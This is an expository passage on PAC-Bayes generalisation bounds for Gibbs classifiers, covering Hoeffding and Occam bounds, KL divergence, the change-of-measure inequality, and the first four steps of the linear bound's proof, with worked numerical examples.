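# PAC-Bayes bounds for Gibbs classifiers: the linear bound, KL divergence and the role of the prior

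## Training error, true error and classifiers that predict at random

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a prediction rule learned from examples performs on new ones. Each bound sets an upper limit on the error rate of a classifier that draws its prediction rule at random from a probability distribution that a learning algorithm has fitted to data. The user can compute this limit from the sample size, the confidence level, the distribution's error on the training examples, and its divergence from a reference distribution that the user chose before seeing those examples. David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s, and later authors have applied them to support vector machines, weighted votes and neural networks. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". "Bayes" refers to Bayesian statistics, from which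 the theory takes the terms "prior" and "posterior", though it does not require Bayes' rule to connect them.

### The learning problem

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) uses weather forecasting, where x is a day's barometric pressure and cloud observations and y is whether it rained. A learner receives a sample S of n examples, which the theory assumes are drawn independently from a single distribution D over pairs, unknown to the learner. A rule h is any function from inputs to labels, such as "predict rain when the pressure is below a certain value".

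A loss scores each prediction with a number between 0 and 1. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. When some errors cost more than others, the costs can be rescaled to fit this range. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000.

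The risk L(h), or true error, is the expected loss of h on a fresh example from D. The empirical risk L_S(h), or training error, is the average loss of h on the n examples in S. The goal is to know L(h), but the learner can compute only L_S(h). A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits L(h) in terms of L_S(h).

Such theorems assume very little. D may be any distribution, labels may be noisy, and no rule has to be perfect. Langford points out that independence is the only assumption that nobody can verify, and even in the weather example it holds only roughly, for days well apart. The new examples must also come from the same D as the old ones. None of the bounds discussed here would apply, in Seldin's example, to a language model trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles and then used on tweets.

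### One rule, fixed in advance

Suppose the learner picks a rule h before looking at S. The n losses of h are then independent random numbers with mean L(h), like tosses of a biased coin, and L_S(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance that such an average falls far below its mean. For every ε above 0,

P( L(h) − L_S(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

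The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential, a step that the proof of the PAC-Bayes bound also uses. For any t > 0, the gap L(h) − L_S(h) reaches ε exactly when exp(tn(L(h) − L_S(h))) reaches exp(tnε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches a value a > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by a, so the probability that the gap reaches ε is at most the mean of the exponential divided by exp(tnε). Because the examples are independent, this mean is a product of n factors, one for each example. Hoeffding's lemma, a separate result about bounded random variables, shows that each factor is at most exp(t²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nt²/8 − ntε). Setting t = 4ε minimizes this bound, which becomes exp(−2nε²).

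Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen small number δ and solving for ε turns the inequality into a bound on the risk. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This report's running example has n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, which gives a gap of 0.039. A rule with training error 0.05 then has a true error of at most 0.089. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare, because the number of errors then varies less than it would at an error rate of one half. Langford recommends computing the exact binomial tail instead, which gives a bound of about 0.063 for 50 errors in 1,000.

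The confidence parameter δ describes the randomness of the sample, since the true error L(h) is fixed, though unknown. If many laboratories each drew 1,000 examples and applied the formula to the same fixed rule with δ = 0.05, on average at most one in twenty would get an upper limit below the true error. A laboratory with such a sample has no way to tell. Misleading samples are possible, just as a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, but their probability shrinks exponentially as n grows.

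### Why selection breaks the guarantee

A learner chooses h because its losses on S are low. The argument above then fails, because the losses of an h that depends on S are no longer independent draws with mean L(h).

Seldin compares choosing the rule with the lowest training error to picking an archer for a competition by asking each candidate for a single shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck. Luck has the same effect on 1,000 rules that each guess labels by independent coin tosses, so that every one has true error 0.5. On 1,000 examples, any particular rule has less than a 1% chance of a training error more than 0.039 below its true error. The lowest training error among the thousand rules is almost always that far below 0.5, and is typically about 0.45.

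In a second example from Seldin, a school has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n students and may choose any mapping from numbers to answers. Some mapping fits all n perfectly, so the training error is zero. At least half the students remain unseen, and the mapping can do no better than guess on them, so its true error is at least 1/4.

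One solution is to hold back some examples, train on the rest, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the held-back examples, which works because the rule was chosen without them. Langford recommends this for reporting results but notes that the learner can no longer use the held-back examples, which can hurt accuracy badly when data are scarce. The guarantee also weakens when a test set is reused, because a researcher who compares several methods on it and keeps the best has used it for selection. A bound that uses all the data for both training and estimating the error needs a guarantee that covers every candidate rule at once.

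### The union bound and the Occam bound

For a finite list of M rules, fixed in advance, the union bound supplies such a guarantee. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Give each rule a failure probability of δ/M in Hoeffding's inequality, and the M failure probabilities add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all M rules at once,

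L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For M = 1,000 in the running example, the gap is √(9.90/2,000) = 0.070, not quite double the 0.039 for a single rule. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the ln M term to having to learn which of M predictors is best. In the birthday example, M is 2 to the power 2n and the gap exceeds 0.83 whatever the sample size, so the bound is consistent with the true error of 1/4 or more but too loose to be useful.

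Nothing forces the learner to treat all rules alike. The Occam bound attaches to each rule h a weight P(h), fixed before the data arrive, such that the weights sum to at most 1, and allows rule h a failure probability of δP(h). Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget", which P divides among the rules. The sum of the failure probabilities is still at most δ, and Hoeffding's inequality for each rule gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all h at once,

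L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Equal weights of 1/M give the previous bound. Unequal weights tighten the bound for rules weighted above 1/M and loosen it for rules weighted below. In Langford's weather example, the constant rule "no rain" makes 38 errors in 100 days. If the forecaster had fixed that rule alone beforehand, a two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 would place its true error between 0.26 and 0.50. If the forecaster had given it a weight of 0.1 and left the rest for other rules, the interval would widen to between 0.22 and 0.54.

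The bound holds even if the weights express no belief and match the truth badly, though a poor choice makes it looser. The weights can also come from a code. A rule that takes k bits to write down can have weight 2^(−k), which makes its ln(1/P(h)) term equal to k ln 2. The bound is named after Occam's razor because these weights favor rules with short descriptions. Seldin applies the idea to binary decision trees of every depth. There are 2^(2^d) trees of depth d, and each gets weight 1/2^(d+1) times 1/2^(2^d). The gaps below all assume n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

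| Rule that the learner returns | Price ln(1/P(h)) | Gap between training error and limit |
|---|---|---|
| The only rule, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.039 |
| One of 1,000 with equal weights | 6.9 | 0.070 |
| Decision tree of depth 3 | 8.3 | 0.075 |
| One of 1,000,000 with equal weights | 13.8 | 0.092 |
| Decision tree of depth 7 | 94.3 | 0.221 |
| Rule with ten 32-bit parameters | 221.8 | 0.335 |

### A continuum of rules

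The last row of the table shows a difficulty. Most rules in practical use have real-valued parameters. The threshold in "predict rain when the pressure is below this value" can be any number, and a neural network has many such parameters. The union bound over M rules is then useless because M is infinite. The Occam bound doesn't solve this. At most k rules can have a weight of 1/k or more, so only countably many rules can have a weight above zero. On a continuum, almost every rule therefore has weight zero and an infinite penalty in the bound.

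Rounding the parameters makes the complexity term in the bound finite again. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, shows that this term is bd ln 2 for rules with d parameters of b bits each. The bound then depends on the rounding. Storing the ten parameters of the table in 64 bits instead of 32 raises the gap in the bound from 0.335 to 0.47, although the rules behave almost identically. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, attributes this looseness to the union bound, which is crude when many rules have very similar losses. The bounds for two nearly identical rules fail on nearly the same samples, but the union bound adds their failure probabilities as if the two failures never coincided.

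Vapnik and Chervonenkis found one solution around 1970, counting only the different ways in which the rules can label the n examples. PAC-Bayes theory instead lets a learner choose a range of rules and predict with one drawn at random from it. Under a uniform distribution P on an interval, for example, any single threshold has weight zero, but a range covering a hundredth of the interval has weight 0.01. A learner that chooses this range incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6.

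### The Gibbs classifier

A Gibbs classifier has a distribution Q over rules in place of a single rule. For each new input x it draws a rule h from Q, predicts h(x), and discards h; the next input gets a fresh draw. Laviolette and Marchand (2005), in *PAC-Bayes Risk Bounds for Sample-Compressed Gibbs Classifiers*, define its risk as the expected risk of a rule drawn from Q:

L(Q) = the average of L(h) over h drawn from Q.

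The empirical risk L_S(Q) is likewise the average of L_S(h) over h drawn from Q. If Q splits evenly between a rule with true error 0.04 and one with true error 0.06, the Gibbs classifier has true error 0.05. If Q puts all its weight on one rule, the Gibbs classifier is deterministic and always predicts with that rule.

By convention, the distribution Q is called the posterior, and the reference distribution P, which generalises the weights of the Occam bound, is called the prior. The learner may choose any distribution as the posterior after seeing the data. The bounds replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P, which the next section defines. When two rules fit the data equally well, the learner can therefore spread Q over both instead of picking one. Laviolette and Marchand observe that, of two Gibbs classifiers with the same training error, the one with the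 broader posterior generally has the smaller risk bound.

A Gibbs classifier is awkward to deploy because it may give different predictions for the same input. Users usually want another predictor built from Q, and a bound on L(Q) does not automatically apply to that predictor.

A user might draw one rule h from Q and keep it, instead of drawing a new one for each prediction. The risk is then L(h), which equals L(Q) only on average over draws. Suppose Q puts weight 0.95 on a perfect rule and 0.05 on a rule that is always wrong. The Gibbs classifier errs on 5% of predictions on average, but a user who keeps one rule has a 5% chance of being wrong every time. Markov's inequality gives only a weak bound on the kept rule's risk, which is at least twice L(Q) with probability at most 1/2 and at least ten times L(Q) with probability at most 1/10.

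The bound also does not cover a single chosen rule h, such as the centre of Q. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) starts from the identity L(Q) = (1 − L(h))·a + L(h)·b, where a is the Gibbs error on the examples that h classifies correctly and b is the Gibbs error on those it gets wrong. If a and b differ, L(h) can be computed from L(Q), a and b. But a and b are averages over parts of D that depend on h, and the classical theorems do not bound such averages. The paper therefore proves a conditional version of these theorems and combines three PAC-Bayes bounds to bound L(h).

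With two possible labels, the weighted majority vote weights each rule's prediction by Q and predicts the label with more than half the total weight. It is deterministic, and its error is at most twice the Gibbs error. To prove this, let W(x, y) be the total Q-weight of the rules that mislabel the example (x, y). The vote can be wrong only when W(x, y) is at least 1/2, so its 0-1 loss on each example is at most 2W(x, y). The average of W(x, y) over D is the probability that a rule drawn from Q mislabels an example drawn from D, which is L(Q), so the vote's error is at most 2L(Q).

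The factor of two cannot be improved in general. If rules holding exactly half the weight err on the same tenth of examples and there are no other errors, the Gibbs risk is 0.05 and the majority vote, counting ties as errors, has risk 0.10. In practice, the vote tends to do better than this worst case. For example, if three equally weighted rules each err on 5% of examples and no two err on the same example, the Gibbs risk is again 0.05, but the vote has zero risk because at least two rules are right on every example.

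*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) finds the factor of two loose in most practical situations, where voting typically beats the Gibbs classifier. Its experiments also show that choosing the weights to minimise the doubled bound usually makes the test error worse. This is unsurprising because the doubled Gibbs risk depends only on how good the rules are individually, not on whether their mistakes coincide. A second-order bound takes shared mistakes into account. The vote errs only where 4W(x, y)² is at least 1, so its risk is at most four times the probability that two rules, drawn independently from Q, both mislabel the same example. For the three rules above, this gives 0.067 instead of 0.10. For identical rules, the second-order bound is twice as large as the first-order one, as *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization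 Bound* (2021) notes. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), most PAC-Bayes analyses still bound a substitute of this sort rather than the vote's own risk.

The **Gibbs posterior** is one choice of Q. It weights rules by an exponential function of their training error, and it matters later because it minimises the linear bound. Despite the shared name, a Gibbs classifier does not have to use the Gibbs posterior and can use any Q.

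### Probably, approximately, and for all Q at once

Leslie Valiant introduced the idea behind the phrase "probably approximately correct". Alquier explains the phrase using Valiant's original case, in which some rule in the list makes no errors. With large probability, the rule with the lowest training error then has a true error approximately equal to the correct value, zero. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to the gap. The PAC-Bayes theorems also allow for both, but they don't assume that a perfect rule exists.

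The strength of PAC-Bayes bounds comes from the order of the phrases "for each Q" and "with probability at least 1 − δ". The weaker statement is that for each Q, with probability at least 1 − δ, L(Q) is at most L_S(Q) plus a small gap. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality when Q is fixed in advance, because the average loss of Q on each example is between 0 and 1. The gap in the running example is 0.039. As with the guarantee for a single fixed rule, the bound is no longer guaranteed if the learner chooses Q by looking at S, because each Q may have its own set of samples on which the bound fails.

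A PAC-Bayes bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample S, every distribution Q over rules satisfies the same inequality: L(Q) is at most L_S(Q) plus a gap that grows with the divergence of Q from P. The samples for which the inequality fails for at least one Q have total probability at most δ. For any other sample, it holds for all Q at once, including the one the learner chooses after seeing the data. The learner may choose Q by Bayes' rule, by gradient descent with noise added to the result, by minimising the bound itself, or by guessing after studying the data. The theorem doesn't require an analysis of the algorithm or an assumption that it found the best Q available.

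Langford describes the procedure as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. The learner first gives the verifier the prior P, and the verifier then releases the n training examples. The learner uses them to choose a posterior Q. The verifier computes the training error of Q and its divergence from P, then puts these and δ into the formula to get an upper bound on the true error, without needing to know how the learner chose Q. The bound is valid only if the learner commits to P before seeing any examples.

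## KL divergence: the price of moving from the prior to the posterior

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the Occam bound's price for a single rule, ln(1/P(h)), with a price for a whole distribution Q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) over h drawn from Q.

On a finite or countable set of rules, Q(h) and P(h) are probabilities, and the KL divergence is the sum of Q(h)·ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the rules. On a continuous set, Q(h) and P(h) are probability densities, and an integral replaces the sum. If Q puts any mass where P puts none, the divergence is infinite by definition.

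Suppose four rules each have prior weight 1/4, and their posterior weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first rule contributes 0.7·ln 2.8, or 0.72, and each of the others contributes 0.1·ln 0.4, or −0.09, so the divergence is 0.45. Rules that lose weight contribute negative terms, but the total is never negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Since −KL(Q‖P) is the Q-average of ln(P(h)/Q(h)), it is at most the logarithm of the Q-average of P(h)/Q(h). That average is the total prior weight of the rules with positive weight under Q, so it is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0. The divergence is zero only when Q equals P.

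Natural logarithms give the KL divergence in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The 20 nats in the running example are therefore about 29 bits, which equals the complexity term in the Occam bound for a rule with a 29-bit description.

### Prices on a finite set of rules

If Q puts all its weight on one rule h, the sum has a single term, ln(1/P(h)). When P is uniform on M rules, this term equals ln M, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 rules. The union bound produces the same term, and Alquier and van Erven both recover the older bounds from PAC-Bayes bounds by taking Q to be a point mass.

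Now let A be a set of rules with total prior weight f, and let Q be the prior restricted to A and scaled up so that its weights sum to 1. If P is uniform, Q is uniform on A. The ratio Q(h)/P(h) is 1/f everywhere on A, so

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/f).

Among posteriors confined to a set A that holds a fraction f of the prior's mass, the prior restricted to A has the smallest KL divergence from the prior, ln(1/f). Any other posterior on A has a divergence of ln(1/f) plus its own divergence from the restricted prior. The minimum depends on A's share of the prior, regardless of how many rules A contains. If the prior is uniform over 1,000 rules and 100 of them do equally well on the sample, spreading Q evenly over those 100 gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while picking one of them gives 6.9. Restricting the prior to a region with half its mass gives 0.7 nats, and a divergence of 20 nats corresponds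 to a region with about one part in 485 million of the prior's mass.

For a countable set of rules, Seldin writes KL(Q‖P) as the Q-average of ln(1/P(h)) minus the entropy of Q, which measures how widely Q spreads its weight. In the example of 100 good rules, the first term is 6.9 and the entropy is ln 100, or 4.6, so the divergence is 2.3. Spreading Q over the 100 rules doesn't raise the training error, since they fit the data equally well. Seldin compares bounds of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis kind, which depend on the whole class of rules, to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance, and PAC-Bayes bounds to one where they pay at the exit for what they took. If the learner keeps Q equal to P, the divergence is zero.

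### Gaussian distributions

When rules have real-valued parameters, the usual choice for both distributions is a Gaussian. Let each rule be a vector of d parameters. Let P be a Gaussian with centre m₀ and standard deviation σ in every direction, and let Q have centre m and the same σ. The normalising constants of the two densities cancel, which leaves

ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) = ( ‖h − m₀‖² − ‖h − m‖² ) / (2σ²).

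For h drawn from Q, the squared distance to m averages dσ², and the squared distance to m₀ averages dσ² + ‖m − m₀‖². The difference gives

KL(Q‖P) = ‖m − m₀‖² / (2σ²).

The number of parameters does not appear in this KL divergence. A divergence of 20 nats allows the centre to move a Euclidean distance of 6.3σ, which could be ten parameters moving by 2σ each or a thousand moving by 0.2σ each.

If Q has its own standard deviation s, the formula gains a second term:

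KL(Q‖P) = ‖m − m₀‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2)·( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ).

The second term is zero when s = σ and positive otherwise, and it grows in proportion to d. A narrow Q has a large KL divergence from the prior, but a wide one includes rules far from the centre that may fit the data badly. Alquier shows that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space, the training error of the Gibbs classifier exceeds that of the rule at its centre by at most L·s·√d.

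One of Alquier's choices is s = σ/√n. With n = 1,000, this adds just under 3 nats per parameter to the KL divergence, or about 30 nats for ten parameters, plus a term for moving the centre. The complexity term in the Occam bound is 222 nats for ten 32-bit parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the same choice of s would add about three million nats, far too many for a useful bound with 1,000 examples. The posterior for such a network has to stay nearly as wide as the prior in most directions.

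### Infinite prices

Once s is well below σ, making Q ten times narrower adds about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per parameter to the KL divergence, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. When Q is a point mass, the KL divergence is infinite by definition, because a continuous prior puts zero mass on any single rule.

With a continuous prior, a PAC-Bayes bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a single rule with real-valued parameters, such as a neural network with fixed weights. The bound still holds, but its upper limit is infinite. Seldin concludes that PAC-Bayes classifiers on continuous sets are inherently random. Spreading Q over a finite number of parameter settings does not help, since these also have zero prior mass. The KL divergence would be finite if P gave the chosen setting positive probability, but the user would have had to name that setting before seeing the data.

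The same problem arises when Q puts weight outside the range of P. If P is uniform on the thresholds between 0 and 1, and Q puts a thousandth of its weight above 1, the divergence is infinite however close the two are elsewhere. Gaussian priors avoid this because their density is positive everywhere.

### Direction and relabelling

KL divergence is not a distance, since swapping P and Q changes its value. The table gives the value in both directions, in nats per parameter, for two Gaussians with the same centre.

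| Width of Q relative to P (s/σ) | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 1/10 | 1.81 | 47.2 |
| 1/100 | 4.11 | 4,995 |

The bounds use KL(Q‖P), which averages the log ratio of Q to P over the rules the learner uses. It can therefore stay moderate even when the prior puts most of its weight on poor rules. The reverse divergence, KL(P‖Q), would penalise the learner for every rule that Q ignores. For example, if P is uniform on an interval and Q is uniform on a hundredth of it, KL(Q‖P) is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

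The KL divergence does not depend on the units of the parameters. If a forecaster converts a pressure threshold from hectopascals to inches of mercury, the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio Q(h)/P(h). Any invertible relabelling of the parameters also leaves the divergence unchanged, as long as it acts on both distributions. A map that merges several parameter settings into one can lower the divergence but never raise it, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

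Rescaling a network's weights under Q can make KL(Q‖P) arbitrarily large without changing the Gibbs classifier. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows this for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weight into such a unit by λ > 0 and dividing the weight out of it by λ leaves the network's predictions unchanged. In the paper's example with a single unit, applying this rescaling to Q while P stays fixed makes KL(Q‖P) grow like λ².

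To fix this, they compute the divergence after applying a map that merges all weight settings related by such rescaling, and they prove that the bound remains valid with this smaller divergence. The smaller divergence has no convenient formula in general, but the divergence between any rescaled copies of Q and P is at least as large, so the user may search for the best rescaling even after seeing the data. In experiments on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the search typically cut the KL term to about a quarter of its size and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell from above 1 to below it.

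### The small kl between two error rates

A second quantity in this literature has almost the same name. The small kl compares two coins with probabilities q and p of landing heads:

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The small kl, written kl(q‖p), is the KL divergence between two distributions on two outcomes, with q and p the probabilities they give to the same outcome. In PAC-Bayes theory, q is usually a training error and p a true error, so kl(0.05‖0.10) = 0.017 measures how far apart those two error rates are. KL(Q‖P) compares two distributions over rules and involves no error rates. Some bounds contain both, with kl(L_S(Q)‖L(Q)) on one side and KL(Q‖P)/n on the other.

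For any set A of rules, if we record only whether a rule is in A, Q and P reduce to Bernoulli distributions with parameters Q(A) and P(A). By the data-processing inequality, this cannot increase the divergence, so kl(Q(A)‖P(A)) is at most KL(Q‖P).

### The change-of-measure inequality

PAC-Bayes bounds use KL divergence because of one inequality. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each rule, with a finite P-average of exp(f). Then for every distribution Q,

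Q-average of f ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( P-average of exp(f) ).

According to Alquier, the result for finite sets goes back to Kullback, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case. Authors call it the change-of-measure inequality or the Donsker–Varadhan inequality.

The proof needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. If KL(Q‖P) is infinite there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, write Z for the P-average of exp(f), and define a new distribution G by

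G(h) = P(h)·exp(f(h)) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the weights of G sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln(Q(h)/G(h)) = ln(Q(h)/P(h)) − f(h) + ln Z, and averaging over h drawn from Q gives

KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − (Q-average of f) + ln Z.

The left side is at least zero, and rearranging gives the inequality. The gap between its two sides is KL(Q‖G), so equality holds if and only if Q = G. When f is a negative multiple of the training error, G is the Gibbs posterior.

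With the four equally weighted rules from earlier, let f be 2 for the first rule and 0 for the others. Then Z is 2.60 and ln Z is 0.95. If Q is a point mass on the first rule, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.39 + 0.95 = 2.34. The distribution G has weight 0.71 on the first rule and 0.10 on each of the others. The average of f under G is 1.42, which equals the sum of G's divergence from P (0.47) and ln Z (0.95).

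### Why the inequality replaces the union bound

The inequality holds for every f and every Q, and it involves no probability over samples. Randomness enters when f depends on the sample, for instance when f(h) is a multiple of the gap L(h) − L_S(h). The right side is then the sum of KL(Q‖P), which depends on the learner's choice of Q but contains no losses, and ln Z, which depends on the sample but not on Q. If Z is not too large, the inequality bounds the average gap for every posterior at once. Seldin points out that applying Markov's inequality once, to Z, is therefore enough even when there are uncountably many rules, whereas the union bound needs one application for each rule.

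In the running example, let A be the set of rules whose true error exceeds their training error on the sample by at least 0.174. By Hoeffding's inequality, any fixed rule belongs to A with probability at most e^(−60) when n = 1,000. If the prior P does not depend on the sample, the average of P(A) over samples is also at most e^(−60). By Markov's inequality, P(A) is then at most 20·e^(−60), or about e^(−57), with probability at least 0.95.

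To turn this into a limit on Q(A), let f equal a constant c > 0 on A and 0 elsewhere. The change-of-measure inequality becomes

c·Q(A) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( 1 + P(A)·(e^c − 1) ).

With c = 57 and a divergence of 20 nats, Q(A) is at most (20 + ln 2)/57, or about 0.36. So, with probability at least 0.95, no posterior within 20 nats of the prior puts more than 37% of its weight on rules this misleading. This limit is crude because it covers only rules with a gap above 0.174, whereas the linear bound applies the inequality to the gap itself.

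The inequality also avoids the looseness that van Erven finds in the union bound when many rules behave alike. Suppose a list contains 1,000 copies of the same rule. The union bound still includes a ln 1,000 term for selecting one, although the selection makes no difference. A uniform Q over the copies equals the uniform prior, so its KL divergence from the prior is zero.

### Other divergences

Researchers have long tried other measures in place of KL. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) lists earlier bounds that use chi-squared and Rényi divergences, and others that use the Wasserstein distance, which measures the cost of moving probability mass from one distribution to the other. The Wasserstein distance can be finite even when P and Q do not overlap. *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Beck, Ochs and Fadili, 2026) extends this approach to general transport costs,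 so the term that replaces KL can be finite even when the prior is continuous and the posterior is a point mass. These bounds require the gap between true and training error to vary little between rules that are close under the chosen cost. This condition must be verified for each learning problem, and the paper does so for linear regression with bounded data, among other cases.

Other work tries to reduce the complexity term where KL is already finite. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) replaces √KL with a divergence that is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order √(KL·TV) + TV. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set, and it never exceeds 1. The gain is large when Q moves a little mass a long way. For example, suppose Q puts 99% of its weight on a Gaussian prior P and 1%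 on a Gaussian 100 times as wide. Then KL(Q‖P) is at least 48, while KL·TV is at most 1/2.

However, the constants matter at moderate sample sizes. With n = 1,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05, their first bound allows a gap of 0.15 even when Q = P. The classical square-root bound that Seldin gives allows 0.12 at a divergence of 20 nats.

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, derive bounds for finite sets of rules from the data-processing inequality for Rényi and related divergences. Under a uniform prior, their bounds reduce in the limit to the Occam bound for small kl. This removes an extra ln(2√n) that a standard PAC-Bayes bound has for point masses, about 4.1 nats when n = 1,000. The linear bound has no such term. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, use the same method to derive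 change-of-measure inequalities for a wide range of divergences. Several are tighter than earlier versions, but the one for KL, the inequality for Q(A) above, is unchanged. They add that the practical implications of their generalisation bounds are not yet fully clear.

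## The linear bound: statement, proof and a worked example

Under the linear PAC-Bayes bound, the true error of a Gibbs classifier is at most its training error plus a multiple of the KL divergence. The proof applies the change-of-measure inequality to a function that is large when a rule's true error is well above its training error.

### The theorem

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the n examples in S are independent draws from D. Before seeing S, the user fixes a prior P and two numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the confidence parameter δ and the trade-off parameter β. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every distribution Q over rules satisfies

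L(Q) ≤ L_S(Q)/β + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)n).

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues state the theorem in this form in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2020). They took it from McAllester's tutorial, which uses the parameter λ = 1/(2(1 − β)) instead of β. McAllester adapted the proof from Olivier Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). The bound is linear because it adds the KL divergence to the training error, whereas many other PAC-Bayes bounds put the divergence inside a square root or another concave function.

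The first term is the training error of the Gibbs classifier multiplied by 1/β, which is 2 when β = 1/2 and 1.11 when β = 0.9. The second term adds the KL divergence, which measures how far Q is from P, to ln(1/δ), which grows with the required confidence. This sum is divided by n and multiplied by 1/(2β(1 − β)), a factor that is smallest at β = 1/2, where it is 2, reaches 5.6 at β = 0.9, and grows without limit as β approaches 0 or 1. A β close to 1 therefore leaves the training error almost unchanged but makes each nat of divergence add much more to the bound.

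For the zero-one loss, the exchange rate between the two terms has a simple form. Let E be the expected number of mistakes that the Gibbs classifier makes on the n training examples. Then the right-hand side equals

( E + λ·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) ) / (βn), with λ = 1/(2(1 − β)).

Adding one nat of KL divergence raises the bound as much as adding λ training mistakes, which is one mistake at β = 1/2 and five at β = 0.9. This equivalence does not depend on n.

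With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all posteriors at once, so a learner can compute the right-hand side for a hundred candidate posteriors and keep the one with the lowest value without correcting for the search. P, δ and β are fixed before the sample is drawn, so the learner cannot choose them this way.

### The proof in six steps

Let γ = −2(1 − β), which lies between −2 and 0. For two error rates q and p, define

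D_γ(q, p) = γq − ln(1 − p + p·exp(γ)).

Here q is a rule's training error and p is its true error. Since γ is negative, D_γ rises when q falls and when p rises, so it is large when a rule's training error is well below its true error. Take β = 1/2, which makes γ = −1, and a rule with true error 0.10. D_γ is −0.035 if the training error is also 0.10, and 0.015 if the training error is 0.05. The proof uses exp(n·D_γ), which for n = 1,000 is about 10^(−15) in the first case and about 4.4 million in the second.

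**Step 1: one fixed rule.** The function exp(γx) is convex, so between x = 0 and x = 1 its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its two endpoints:

exp(γx) ≤ 1 − x + x·exp(γ).

Let x be the loss of a fixed rule h on a random example, which is where the proof uses the assumption that losses lie between 0 and 1. Averaging over examples shows that the mean of exp(γx) is at most 1 − L(h) + L(h)·exp(γ). Now exp(γn·L_S(h)) is a product of n such factors, one for each example. The examples are independent, so the mean of the product is the product of the means, which is at most (1 − L(h) + L(h)·exp(γ))^n. Dividing both sides by this last quantity gives

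sample-average of exp( n·D_γ(L_S(h), L(h)) ) ≤ 1.

This is an equality for the zero-one loss, because the line and the curve meet at 0 and 1. The rarity of misleading samples therefore exactly offsets the values in the millions that occur on them.

**Step 2: average over the prior.** By step 1, each rule's sample-average is at most 1, so the average of these numbers over h drawn from P is also at most 1. This step needs only that the weights of P sum to 1.

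**Step 3** swaps the two averages. Because exp(n·D_γ) is never negative, its double average is the same in either order, so the sample-average of the P-average is also at most 1. The swap requires P to be the same distribution for every sample. Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, note that this is where the proof uses the independence of prior and sample.

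**Step 4: Markov's inequality.** For a given sample S, let Z(S) be the P-average of exp(n·D_γ(L_S(h), L(h))). By step 3, the mean of Z(S) over samples is at most 1, so Z(S) exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Therefore, ln Z(S) ≤ ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example, Z(S) is at most 20 on at least 95% of samples.

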